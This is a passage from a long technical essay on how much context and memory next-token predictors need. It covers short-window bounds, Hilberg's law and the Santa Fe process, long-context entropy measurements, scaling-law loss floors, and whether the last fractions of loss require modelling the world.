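Missing one entry in the light-switch text adds 0.693 nats to a predictor's loss, but only on the final word. If the list has a thousand entries, that is less than 0.0007 nats per token. Training lowers the average loss, so it favors tracking distant events only to the extent that doing so helps on average. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) bounded this benefit in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. They proved that the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens has an average excess loss of at most *I*/ℓ, where *I* is the excess entropy, the information that the past and future share.

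### Why short windows do well on average

Whenever a short-window predictor does much worse than one that uses the whole past, the next token carries information about the part of the past outside the window. That token then enters the window and helps with later predictions. The past and future share only *I* nats of information, so the short-window predictor can't keep doing much worse for long.

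The proof is short for a stationary process, one whose statistics are the same at every position. Let *e<sub>k</sub>* be the average excess loss of the best predictor with a window of *k* tokens. This predictor makes the best use of its window, so its excess loss is just the information that the window leaves out:

$$e_k=I(\text{tokens before the window};\ \text{next token}\mid \text{the } k \text{ tokens in the window}).$$

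The chain rule for mutual information adds up what the past tells us about each future token in turn:

$$I=I(\text{past};x_1)+I(\text{past};x_2\mid x_1)+I(\text{past};x_3\mid x_1,x_2)+\cdots$$

In the third term, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> act as a window of two tokens, and the past is everything before them. The third term is therefore *e*<sub>2</sub>, and in the same way the first is *e*<sub>0</sub> and the second is *e*<sub>1</sub>. So

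$$I=e_0+e_1+e_2+\cdots$$

A longer window never makes the best predictor worse, so these terms never increase. The first ℓ terms are each at least *e*<sub>ℓ</sub>, and their sum is at most *I*. Hence ℓ*e*<sub>ℓ</sub> ≤ *I*, which is the theorem.

The process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit provides a check. Its past and future share ln 3, or 1.099 nats.

| Window length | Average excess loss (nats) | Limit *I*/ℓ |
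|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | none |
| 1 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.366 |

The excess losses add up to ln 3, as the proof requires.

### A million hidden states

Given the current state of a hidden Markov model, the future is independent of the past. The mutual information *I* between past and future is therefore at most the entropy of that state, which is at most ln *n* for *n* states. For a million states, *I* is at most 13.8 nats. A window of 138 tokens is then enough to reduce the excess loss to 0.1 nats, which means the predictor gives the actual token about 10 per cent less probability, on average, than the ideal predictor does. About 1,380 tokens are enough to reduce it to 0.01 nats.

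The distance between related tokens makes no difference. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats a fixed string of bits forever. If the string is a million random bits, each bit repeats the one a million places earlier. But the last thirty bits almost always occur at only one place in the string, so a predictor that has stored the string can use them to find its place without keeping count.

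A short window can still hold a lot of information. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a window of 138 tokens can hold up to 1,493 nats, over a hundred times as much as a record of the hidden state. The predictor doesn't have to infer the state because it keeps the raw tokens. Sharan and colleagues cite a proof that exact prediction can require memory exponential in *I*.

### The cost in data

The best 138-token predictor has the right probabilities for every possible window. A table of them would have 50,000<sup>138</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>648</sup>. Most of these windows are gibberish and could be left out, but a table built from a corpus of ten trillion tokens would have at most ten trillion rows, and nearly all the windows in a new document would be missing from it.

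An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens, and an *n*-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the previous *n* − 1 tokens in its training text. Better storage makes it possible to count longer sequences, but long sequences in new text often never occurred in the training text. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-gram counts would take 28 terabytes. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) replaced the table with the text itself and a sorted index of every position in it, which together take seven bytes per token and can be used to count sequences of any length. They indexed 360 billion tokens, then took contexts from new documents and looked for the longest sequence at the end of each that also occurred in the indexed text. The median length was six tokens, so for at least half of the contexts, a longer sequence would have had no match.

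A cleverer method might need less data. A hidden Markov model with a million states and 50,000 token types has only about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, and a learner with unlimited computing time could manage with a number of observations roughly proportional to that. But Sharan and colleagues prove that for some hidden Markov models with *n* states and *d* token types, any learner whose running time is polynomial in *d* needs at least

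$$d^{\,c\ln n/\varepsilon}$$

observations to reach an excess loss of ε, where *c* is a constant. Apart from the constant, that is as many as counting needs. The proof assumes that a certain problem about logical constraints is hard. Given a long list of constraints on yes-or-no variables, the problem is to tell whether someone generated the list from a hidden solution, with some errors, or at random.

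For small vocabularies, Sharan and colleagues use a different assumption, about a harder version of the light switch. The process emits random bits, then several more bits that each give the parity of some subset of the first ones, and it occasionally flips one of these parity bits. The learner doesn't know which bits belong to which subset. It could find the subsets by solving linear equations if there were no errors, but with errors the fastest algorithm they cite takes almost exponential time.

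These processes are worst cases, built to be hard to learn. Networks do learn to predict human writing from a feasible amount of text, so human writing must have some regularity that these processes lack. Sharan and colleagues suggest that this regularity may be robustness to noise. Human writing is robust in the sense that a misprint rarely changes the rest of a document, whereas a single wrong bit reverses a parity.

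### Why the window can't be much shorter

The bound *I*/ℓ is close to the best possible. Consider a process that emits 900 random bits, repeats the first 100, and then starts again with new ones. Suppose the predictor always knows its position in this cycle. Each repeated bit first appeared 900 bits earlier, so a 900-bit window would bring the excess loss to zero. With an 899-bit window, the predictor has to give even odds on each repeated bit, and its average excess loss is 100 × 0.693 / 1,000, or 0.0693 nats. Averaged over the cycle, the past and future share 62.4 nats of information, so the theorem's bound is 62.4 / 899, or 0.0694 nats.

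Sharan and colleagues also prove a general version for hidden Markov models. For any excess loss ε below a quarter and any large enough *n*, there is a model with *n* states for which no window shorter than a constant times ln *n*/ε is sufficient, even for predictors with unlimited computing time. For any one process with finite *I*, however, the excess loss eventually falls faster than 1/ℓ, because the terms *e<sub>k</sub>* never increase and have a finite sum.

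### What a low average loss leaves out

Sharan and colleagues consider their theorem good news for tasks where the goal is low average error, such as financial forecasting. For language, they suggest it shows that average error is a poor measure, because a predictor that sees only short passages can score well even though no short passage of a narrative conveys its main message. They propose testing predictors at selected positions, as a set of questions about the text would, or giving more credit for predicting uncommon words. But they suspect that a similar theorem might hold even when uncommon words get more credit.

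This is a serious problem for the claim that every near-ideal predictor must track the state of the world. If the information shared by the past and future, *I*, is 13.8 nats, a predictor with an excess loss of 0.1 nats may have ignored everything more than 138 tokens back. The theorem is less helpful to sceptics if *I* keeps growing with the length of the text, as it may in human writing.

Sceptics also can't conclude that language models are tables of surface statistics, because nobody could collect enough text to fill such a table, just as no network could store Block's table. A network that predicts well after new contexts must be using something more compact. But it could handle many new sentences by treating "the tired dog" and "the furry dog" alike, without representing any particular dog or what has happened to it.

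### The best prediction for a given memory

Windows limit how far back a predictor can see. Predictive rate–distortion theory instead limits how much information it can keep, wherever in the past that information comes from. If *Z* is a summary of the past, the aim is to find

$$\min_Z\ I(\text{past};\text{future}\mid Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(\text{past};Z)\le R.$$

*R* is the memory available, and the goal is to minimise the information about the future that the summary loses. Varying *R* gives a curve of the best possible prediction for each amount of memory. This fills a gap in the theory of causal states, which requires a predictor to keep distinctions but doesn't rank them by how much they help.

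*Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) shows how to calculate the curve from a process's causal states when those are known. When the penalty for memory is close to zero, the best summary of the past is the causal state itself. As the penalty grows, the best summary merges some states. In one process with three causal states, it keeps all three separate under a small penalty and merges two of them under a larger one. Hahn and Futrell (2019), in *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference*, trained recurrent networks on sequences from this process with a penalty for memory, and the networks' summaries formed the same groups.

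They also tested whether a network could handle causal states it had never seen. A program chose 15 symbols at random from an alphabet of three and repeated them in reverse order. Each of the roughly 14 million possible strings is a separate causal state. After training on three million examples, the network predicted the second half of new sequences almost perfectly. A table built from the same examples would have had no entry for most of those sequences. At first the network's summaries took more memory than necessary, but with six million examples they were close to the theoretical minimum.

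Nobody knows the causal states of natural language, so Hahn and Futrell estimated the curve with neural networks. They first replaced English words with part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, and used 15 of these tags to predict the next 15. The best summaries gave about 1.1 nats of information about the future but took about 20 nats of memory. For actual words, in five languages, the memory rose to up to 60 nats, more than ten times the information gained. Each extra nat of memory brought a roughly constant improvement at the low end of the curve, but near the top, tiny improvements took a great deal of memory.

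A network therefore needs little memory to predict a sentence roughly but a lot to predict it accurately. The memory figures are upper bounds, because a better network might use smaller summaries. The experiment used only 15 words of context, so it can't measure how much memory it takes to follow a plot.

### How many predictions can counting reproduce?

The infini-gram program of Liu and colleagues predicts from the longest matching sequence it can find. In human-written documents, it gave 47 per cent of tokens a probability above one half, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was over 75 per cent. The program was good at completing long words, common phrases and names it had already started, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. Mixing its predictions with those of neural language models cut the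 models' perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by up to 73 per cent, so its counts must have contained information that the networks had not learned.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well counts of token sequences describe a transformer's predictions. Each of his rules uses up to seven recent tokens, each of which is kept, dropped or replaced by a wildcard that matches any token. For every prediction, he chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's most likely token matched the transformer's in 78 per cent of cases on simple children's stories and 68 per cent on Wikipedia.

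These figures overstate how much the transformer resembles a table. Nguyen chose each rule from 378 candidates after seeing the transformer's prediction. Specifying that choice can take up to 8.6 bits, while the transformer's average loss on the children's stories was about 1.6 bits per token. A single fixed method, which used the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer 56.7 per cent of the time. Nguyen calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations because they give no way to predict which one will fit. Which rule fits could depend on what is happening in the story.

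During training, the transformer's predictions moved away from rules that used four tokens or fewer and towards those that used six or seven. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a similar finding for a small GPT-2 model. Increasing model size appears to have a similar effect. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation between 5-gram scores and the predictions of the openly available Pythia models fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion.

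In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared the predictions of Pythia models with counts of what followed each full context in their training data. Larger models generally came closer to the counts. The match was almost perfect for 20 per cent of the contexts tested, but many predictions were very different from the counts. Izzo deliberately included many common contexts. In an ordinary sample, about 99 per cent of contexts would have occurred only once, apart from duplicated passages. The counts would then give all the probability to a single continuation, so a model that always matched them would have memorised its training text.

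In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context modern language models need. They took tokens a model predicted correctly and confidently from the full context, then found the shortest window that gave the same result. For 75 to 80 per cent of these tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in government reports and book chapters. The selection leaves out tokens the model predicted wrongly or without confidence, and distant context may matter more for those. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole next-token distribution to stay nearly the same, not just the top choice, the model needed more context.

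A prediction can also need little context but still depend on a general skill. For example, predicting the answer to an unfamiliar three-digit sum depends on addition.

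## How much does the distant past of a text tell about what follows?

The bound *I*/ℓ on the excess loss of short windows is useful only if *I*, the information that a text's past and future share, is finite. It is finite for any hidden Markov model with finitely many states, but it may not be for human writing. In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed a law under which the shared information keeps growing as a power of the text's length. If he was right, no predictor with a fixed amount of memory can be perfect.

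### From a guessing game to a power law

In 1951, Claude Shannon showed people the previous *n* characters of a text and asked them to guess the next one. He used their success rate to bound the conditional entropy of the next character, which is the uncertainty left after seeing those *n* characters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the uncertainty would be 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated about 1 bit for English, and he thought the figure stopped falling at around 100 characters of context.

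Researchers can now run the same test with language models. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model on 925 Reddit stories. The loss averaged 2.56 nats per token, or between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character at three or four characters per token, which is close to Shannon's figure.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the figure reflects the way stories divide into parts. They had a language model split each story into at most four coherent parts, then keep splitting the parts until it reached single tokens. The sizes of the parts resembled those from random splitting, which produces trees with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. Children's stories fitted trees with fewer branches, and poetry fitted trees with more. The match is suggestive, but the two numbers could agree by coincidence,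 because the entropy of the trees measures how many ways a text can be divided rather than how many ways it can be worded.

Hilberg redrew Shannon's graph with logarithmic scales and saw about a dozen points close to a straight line. Let *H*(*n*) be the entropy of a whole block of *n* characters. Hilberg proposed that it grows in proportion to √*n*, even for very long texts. The entropy per character would then fall to zero, and a reader of enough text could predict the next character with near certainty. The computational linguist Łukasz Dębowski (2018), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, considers this unrealistic, though he adds that he may be wrong. A weaker form of the law allows for some permanent uncertainty:

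$$H(n)=hn+An^{b},\qquad 0<b<1.$$

Here *h* is the entropy rate, the uncertainty per character that no amount of context removes, and *b* is the Hilberg exponent. The conditional entropy of the next character is the amount by which one more character increases *H*:

$$H(n+1)-H(n)\approx h+Ab\,n^{b-1}.$$

The excess over *h* therefore falls as *n*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. Halving it takes 2<sup>1/(1−*b*)</sup> times as much context, which is four times if *b* is 0.5 and 32 times if *b* is 0.8.

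The information that two adjacent blocks share is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the two together:

$$2H(n)-H(2n)=(2-2^{b})\,A\,n^{b}.$$

The entropy rate cancels out, and what remains grows without limit.

### A source that keeps stating new facts

In simpler sources, consecutive blocks share much less information. If a source has a fixed number of unknown parameters, the shared information grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the block length, as Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby explained in 2001. A coin of unknown bias has one such parameter. After *n* tosses, an observer can estimate the bias to within roughly 1/√*n*, or about ½ log₂ *n* binary digits. The next block of tosses depends on the same bias, so the two blocks share roughly that much information.

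Dębowski invented the Santa Fe process, a source that obeys Hilberg's law. Each token names a numbered fact and states whether it is true, as in "fact 7, yes". Coin tosses settle the truth of every fact before the text begins, and the answers never change. The source picks each fact number independently, choosing fact *k* with probability proportional to *k*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is greater than 1. Low-numbered facts come up often, but new ones keep appearing however long the text runs.

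Earlier tokens don't help a reader predict which fact will come next, but they do reveal its value if the fact has already appeared. Otherwise, both values are equally likely. A fact's value therefore adds one bit to the entropy of the text the first time the fact appears, and nothing after that. In bits, *H*(*n*) equals *hn* plus the expected number of distinct facts in *n* tokens, where *h* is the entropy of the fact number.

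Suppose the exponent α is 2. Fact *k* then has probability 6/(π²*k*²), so fact 1 accounts for 61 per cent of tokens, and fact 100 appears about once in 16,000. The probability that *n* tokens never mention fact *k* is about *e*<sup>−6*n*/(π²*k*²)</sup>. Adding up the probabilities that each fact does appear gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-e^{-6n/(\pi^2k^2)}\right)\approx\sqrt{\frac{6n}{\pi}}\approx1.38\sqrt{n}.$$

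A million tokens therefore contain about 1,380 distinct facts. The entropy rate is 2.36 bits, so *H*(*n*) is about 2.36*n* + 1.38√*n*, which is Hilberg's law with *b* = ½. In general, *b* is 1/α.

| Source | Information shared by adjacent blocks of 1,000 tokens (bits) | By adjacent blocks of 1,000,000 tokens (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 0, 1 and a random bit | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Coin of unknown bias, all biases equally likely | 3.9 | 8.9 |
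| Santa Fe process with α = 2 | 25 | 810 |

The past and future of the Santa Fe process share infinitely many bits, but a predictor with a short memory does very well. After *n* tokens, the probability that the next one contains a new fact is about 0.69/√*n*. A predictor that uses only the last 10,000 tokens has an excess loss of 0.007 bits per token, compared with 0.0007 for one that uses the last million.

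### Facts and words

Real texts don't number their facts, so nobody can count them this way. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, relates the number of facts to something that we can count, the distinct word-like strings in a text. His theorem about facts and words compares how fast three quantities grow with the length of the text:

growth exponent of the facts a reader can infer ≤ growth exponent of the information adjacent blocks share ≤ growth exponent of the distinct word-like strings.

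The word-like strings come from a compression method called prediction by partial matching, or PPM. It predicts each character by counting what followed the last *k* characters earlier in the text. The value of *k* that compresses the text best sets the length of the strings, and each different string of that length counts as one word. (Strictly, the last quantity in the theorem also includes *k* itself, which is usually far smaller than the number of strings.)

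The first inequality holds because a fact a reader could infer from either of two blocks is information the blocks share, and each fact contributes one bit. The second holds, roughly, because the information one block gives the compressor about the next is a table of counts, and the table's size depends on the number of distinct strings.

The theorem assumes that the source has a finite alphabet and the same statistics at every position. It also assumes that the facts are independent coin tosses that stay fixed for the whole text, and that some fixed method can recover each of them from any long enough passage, wherever the passage starts. A character's position in one scene of a novel is not a fact in this sense, because other passages don't reveal it. A second version of the theorem replaces the coin tosses with a particular sequence of binary digits that no program much shorter than the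 sequence can print.

Dębowski counted the word-like strings in 35 of Shakespeare's plays. Their number grew in steps that roughly followed a power law, unlike the number in a random shuffle of the same characters. This is consistent with the number of facts also growing as a power, but doesn't prove it, because the theorem only puts an upper limit on that number. Dębowski calls the inference weak. He had also constructed a source in which the shared information grows as a power of the text's length, although a reader can infer no permanent facts from it.

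### Ten thousand characters of context

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) extended Shannon's measurement to contexts a hundred times longer. They used four language models with one to eight billion parameters and tested them mainly on C4, a public collection of web pages. For each context length, they averaged the code length, which is the loss on the actual next token, over tens of thousands of passages.

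Code lengths on C4 were still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Code lengths on Wikipedia also kept falling, while those on poetry were higher and seemed to level off. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its predictions from short contexts soon approached their final quality, but those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

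About half of the improvement at long contexts came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty, and the other half came from a small improvement on the remaining tokens. Some of that near certainty would come from repeated phrases, which a transformer can copy without representing what they describe.

The averages describe long documents, because they exclude web pages and Wikipedia articles shorter than 4,096 tokens. The differences between genres may also depend on the models' training data. Code length is only an upper bound on the conditional entropy, so if a model uses long contexts better than short ones, its code length can fall as the context grows even where the true conditional entropy doesn't.

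Scheibner and colleagues therefore also measured long-range dependence without a model. They took about a billion pairs of characters at each distance and calculated how much information one character gives about the other. On C4, this information fell as roughly the −0.12 power of the distance, over at least a hundredfold range of distances, so a tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only 24 per cent. On Wikipedia there was less information, and it seemed to drop faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

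Characters thousands of places apart may be related only because some kinds of page use certain characters more than others. Scheibner and colleagues counted capital letters, digits and punctuation marks as separate characters, so if some pages are price lists and others are stories, a digit in one place makes a digit more likely anywhere else on the page. Code lengths could also fall simply because the reader gradually works out which kind of page it is. Scheibner and colleagues point out that the code length would level off once the reader knew. If it is still falling at 10,000 characters, the remaining uncertainty for someone who already knows the kind of page must be less than half a bit per character.

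### What finite data can support

The same curves also fit a formula that does level off. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) starts from a random grammar, a set of rules with random weights that expand hidden symbols into sentences. In its account of long contexts, every rule has a two-way switch, and each document has its own settings. A reader discovers a setting when the document first uses that rule. This works like the Santa Fe process, with grammatical rules in place of facts. The number of rules discovered grows roughly as a power of the length of the text.

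De Giuli fitted this formula to the curves of Scheibner and colleagues. In the fits, the code length levels off at 0.69 to 0.84 bits per character for web pages and Wikipedia, and at 1.20 for poetry. Most of the fits are very close over a wide range of context lengths. But for two of the models, the measured code length kept falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the formula is nearly flat. De Giuli also read the data off published graphs and adjusted some of the fits by hand, so these limits are rough estimates.

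Two different laws can look alike over a limited range. Suppose the code length is 0.82 bits at 1,000 characters. One formula, 0.72 + 0.10 × (*n*/1,000)<sup>−0.64</sup>, levels off at 0.72, while another, 0.82 × (*n*/1,000)<sup>−0.043</sup>, keeps falling toward zero. Between 1,000 and 10,000 characters, they differ by at most about 0.013 bits, which is less than the noise De Giuli estimates in the data. At a million characters, the first gives 0.72 and the second 0.61. Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, warns that fitting a power plus a constant can be numerically unstable, and he regards it as an open question whether English has an entropy rate of zero.

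Estimates of the Hilberg exponent also disagree. Hilberg's figure was 0.5, from contexts of up to 100 characters. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) cites about 0.8, from PPM compression of very large collections of text, with little difference between languages. De Giuli's fits give between 0.09 and 0.36. Halving the excess takes about three times as much context at an exponent of 0.36, and 32 times as much at 0.8.

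The estimates may differ because they measure different things. PPM starts untrained, so it has to learn spelling, vocabulary and common phrases from the text it compresses. A trained language model has already learned most of this, so its curve mainly shows what it learns from the current document.

The choice of compressor can even create the appearance of a power law. Dębowski (2014), in *Hilberg Exponents*, reports that estimates from the Lempel–Ziv method, another standard compression technique, grow roughly as a power law both for natural language and for a source with a fixed number of parameters. With a different code, the estimates still followed a power law for language but grew logarithmically for the other source.

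The measurements show that additional context keeps improving prediction well beyond Shannon's 100 characters, at least in long web pages and articles. But no finite set of measurements can show that growth continues forever. A source whose next character depended on only the last 10,000 could match every result up to that length, and growth would then level off. Hilberg's law remains a conjecture for unlimited lengths.

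### From word frequencies to scaling laws

If the law does hold, it limits how fast training can improve a model. The neural scaling law is the observation that a model's loss tends to fall as a power of the amount of training text, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Dębowski derives a version of it from word frequencies in four steps:

1. By Zipf's law, the *k*-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to *k*<sup>−α</sup>. The derivation takes α to be greater than 1.
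2. The number of distinct words in *t* tokens then grows roughly as *t*<sup>1/α</sup>, which linguists call Heaps' law.
3. If each new word brings some information that the earlier text did not contain, the entropy has a term that grows at least as fast, which gives Hilberg's law with *b* = 1/α.
4. A model trained on *t* tokens can't know what those tokens never mentioned, so its excess loss on new text can't fall faster than *t*<sup>*b*−1</sup>.

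A similar argument applies to the size of the model. In the Santa Fe process with α = 2, if a predictor has stored only the 1,000 most common facts, about 0.06 per cent of tokens will involve a fact it hasn't stored, which adds an average of 0.0006 bits per token to its loss. To halve this excess loss, the predictor has to store twice as many facts, but it needs four times as much training text to find them.

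With *b* at 0.8, the excess loss can in theory fall no faster than the inverse 0.2 power of the amount of training data and the inverse 0.25 power of the model's size. Dębowski compares these exponents with the 0.095 and 0.076 found in an early study of language models, though fitted loss curves vary widely between studies. The slower improvement in that study is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a limit, but the theorem doesn't explain the measured values.

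Step 3 requires the words to add new information, but that information doesn't have to be about the world. When a novel introduces a character with an invented surname, the letters of the name are hard to predict the first time and easy afterwards. Dębowski points out that arbitrary spellings could produce Hilberg's law in this way. He doesn't think this rules out an explanation based on facts, since a language may need about as much information for its vocabulary as for the things it describes.

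### A need for knowledge, not for a mechanism

If the shared information is unlimited, no fixed finite memory is enough for a perfect predictor. In the Santa Fe process with α = 2, a memory of 1,000 bits is too small once two adjacent blocks are each longer than about 1.5 million tokens, because the blocks then share more than 1,000 bits. The same reasoning applies to a network's state and parameters together, which hold a finite number of bits.

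But the best way to predict the Santa Fe process is to keep a list of its facts. The facts are independent, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next one, and no rule can shorten the list. Dębowski interprets the facts as a description of a world and the tokens as consistent statements about it. A perfect predictor would then have to represent much of that world's state. It would not need rules for how the world changes, because it never does, and it would not need to relate one fact to another.

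Dębowski describes a variant in which each fact's value has a fixed probability of flipping between mentions. If that probability is 0.1, an earlier mention provides 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, and the law still holds with the same exponent. The predictor now has to replace old values with new ones, as it would when Mary moves the keys to the drawer, but it still doesn't need information about how one fact affects another.

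Conversely, a task can require a mechanism but add almost nothing to the shared information. Tracking the five balls requires working out the effect of every swap, but their current order carries only 6.9 bits, less than seven Santa Fe facts carry.

The amount of information that a text's past and future share also doesn't depend on how a predictor stores it. If a long text keeps stating distances between the fifty towns, that amount is the same whether the predictor stores the map or the table.

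## Do the last fractions of the loss depend on modelling the world?

A better understanding of the world could lower a model's loss only as far as the entropy of the text. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing, but researchers estimate it by training many models of different sizes, fitting a curve to their losses and extending the curve to a model with unlimited parameters and data.

### A floor that no model has reached

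The best-known curve comes from the 2022 study that introduced Chinchilla. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. *E* is the irreducible term, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 nats per token. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI read the data points off one of the original graphs, fitted the same formula and got 1.82. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two versions predict similar losses, 1.94 and 1.97 nats. But the part above *E* is 0.25 nats in the original fit and 0.16 in the later one.

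Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted the Chinchilla data with a different formula:

$$L=E+(L_0-E)\,\frac{h}{1+h},\qquad h=\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{T^{\beta}}+\frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}.$$

*T* is the total number of training tokens, *D* is the number of distinct ones, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The last term in *h* accounts for models that are too large for their data. On five published sets of language-model results, this formula predicted the losses of held-out training runs better than competing formulas did. Yet its estimate of *E* for the Chinchilla data is 1.46, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 1.88. So a formula can extrapolate well to somewhat larger models and still leave the loss floor almost undetermined.

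According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor *E* out of a fit to six Pythia models also changes the curve's exponent by nearly a factor of two.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates a loss floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web pages collected in August 2026, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The paper cuts the range off at 0.334 because a model had already reached that loss. The best model's excess loss on these pages could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.074 nats per byte (about 0.35 nats per token). The paper calls this uncertainty the most important limitation of its results.

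Even a precise value of *E* wouldn't measure the entropy of language. Bryant and Liu stress that a fit holds only for one family of networks, one training recipe and one distribution of training text. If no network in the family can learn to factor, for instance, the extra loss from failing to predict prime factors stays in *E* however large the networks become, although the ideal predictor would avoid it. *E* could also include loss from other abilities the family lacks. It also depends on how much context the models see, and Scheibner and colleagues found that code lengths were still falling at 10,000 characters of context.

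### What is left after spelling and grammar

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known argument that the remaining loss is special, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he describes what a model learns as its loss falls. The figures are rough and in bits per character:

| Loss | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every byte is equally likely |
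| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Just under 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Sentences that make sense, such as "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people know, on the estimate of human performance that he uses |

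Each stage saves less than the one before. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on a sentence of 73 characters, or 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly affects the average. Gwern puts the cost of forgetting that a character has died at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. His argument is roughly this:

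1. Simple regularities that occur everywhere save the most, so models learn them first.
2. Once a model has learned them, the errors that remain are those that take reasoning or knowledge to avoid.
3. People can reason and have this knowledge, and they have a lower loss than the models of 2020.
4. A model that closes the gap must therefore have learned to reason and know such things too.

He sums this up as "The last bits are deepest." He says the argument had not convinced him earlier because learning the subtler regularities might take more text than exists, or a model might use all its capacity to memorise more facts and phrases. GPT-3's performance persuaded him that these obstacles were not fatal.

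### One token in a thousand

Suppose an inference about the situation in a text matters for one token in 1,000. Whenever it matters, it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.25 to 0.9. The average saving is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.25}\approx0.0013\text{ nats per token}.$$

Nobody would notice this on a loss curve, but over ten trillion tokens it adds up to 18.5 billion bits, or about 2.3 gigabytes. By the break-even rule, that would justify machinery with more than 18 billion parameters, at the rate of one bit per parameter that Qiu and colleagues found for their code.

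This answers the objection that such inferences are too rare to be worth learning, at least for a predictor that minimises total description length.

The same figures also count against Gwern's argument, because a model can reduce its loss by 0.0013 nats in many other ways. For example, raising the probability of an almost certain token from 0.99 to 0.999 saves 0.009 nats, so doing this for one token in seven would save as much as making the inference. Two models could therefore have the same loss when only one of them can make the inference, and a model could come within 0.0013 nats of the ideal loss without being able to make it at all.

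Differences between training runs are also much larger than this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested three copies of a 9.7-billion-parameter model, trained from different random seeds. Averaging the copies' log probabilities gave a loss about 0.05 nats per token lower than a typical copy's, forty times the saving from the inference.

### Deep, rare or merely unpredictable?

The central estimate is that about 95 per cent of the best model's loss on recent web pages is irreducible, with a full range of 78 to 100 per cent. Much of that loss must come from names nobody could foresee and choices between equally good words. No understanding of the world would remove it, so the argument is about the small remainder.

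For a calibrated model, one whose 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time, that remainder has a precise meaning. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the excess loss is then

$$I(\text{next token};\ \text{context}\mid\text{the model's prediction}),$$

the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the prediction. The predictor that ignored the openings of the restaurant reviews, for example, is perfectly calibrated, and its whole excess loss is information that it failed to use.

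Real models are close to calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the predictions of 45 public models with a method that didn't use the context, and lowered the loss by less than 0.34 per cent in every case. A more flexible adjustment might do better, but the result suggests that the excess comes mostly from information the models missed rather than from general over- or underconfidence. This supports Gwern's second premise up to a point, since the context does contain something the models haven't used. But the result doesn't show whether that is a clue to the murderer's identity or a slight preference for one spelling.

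Frequency may explain the order of learning better than depth does. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that networks acquire separate pieces of knowledge and skill, starting with those they use most often. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, so does the fall in loss. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) similarly explains the falling loss as coverage of rarer and rarer patterns. On these accounts, a model learns something late because it is rare, whether it is an obscure surname or a difficult inference. The Santa Fe process is an extreme case, in which there are only unrelated facts to learn, yet the loss keeps falling as a power law in the amount of training data.

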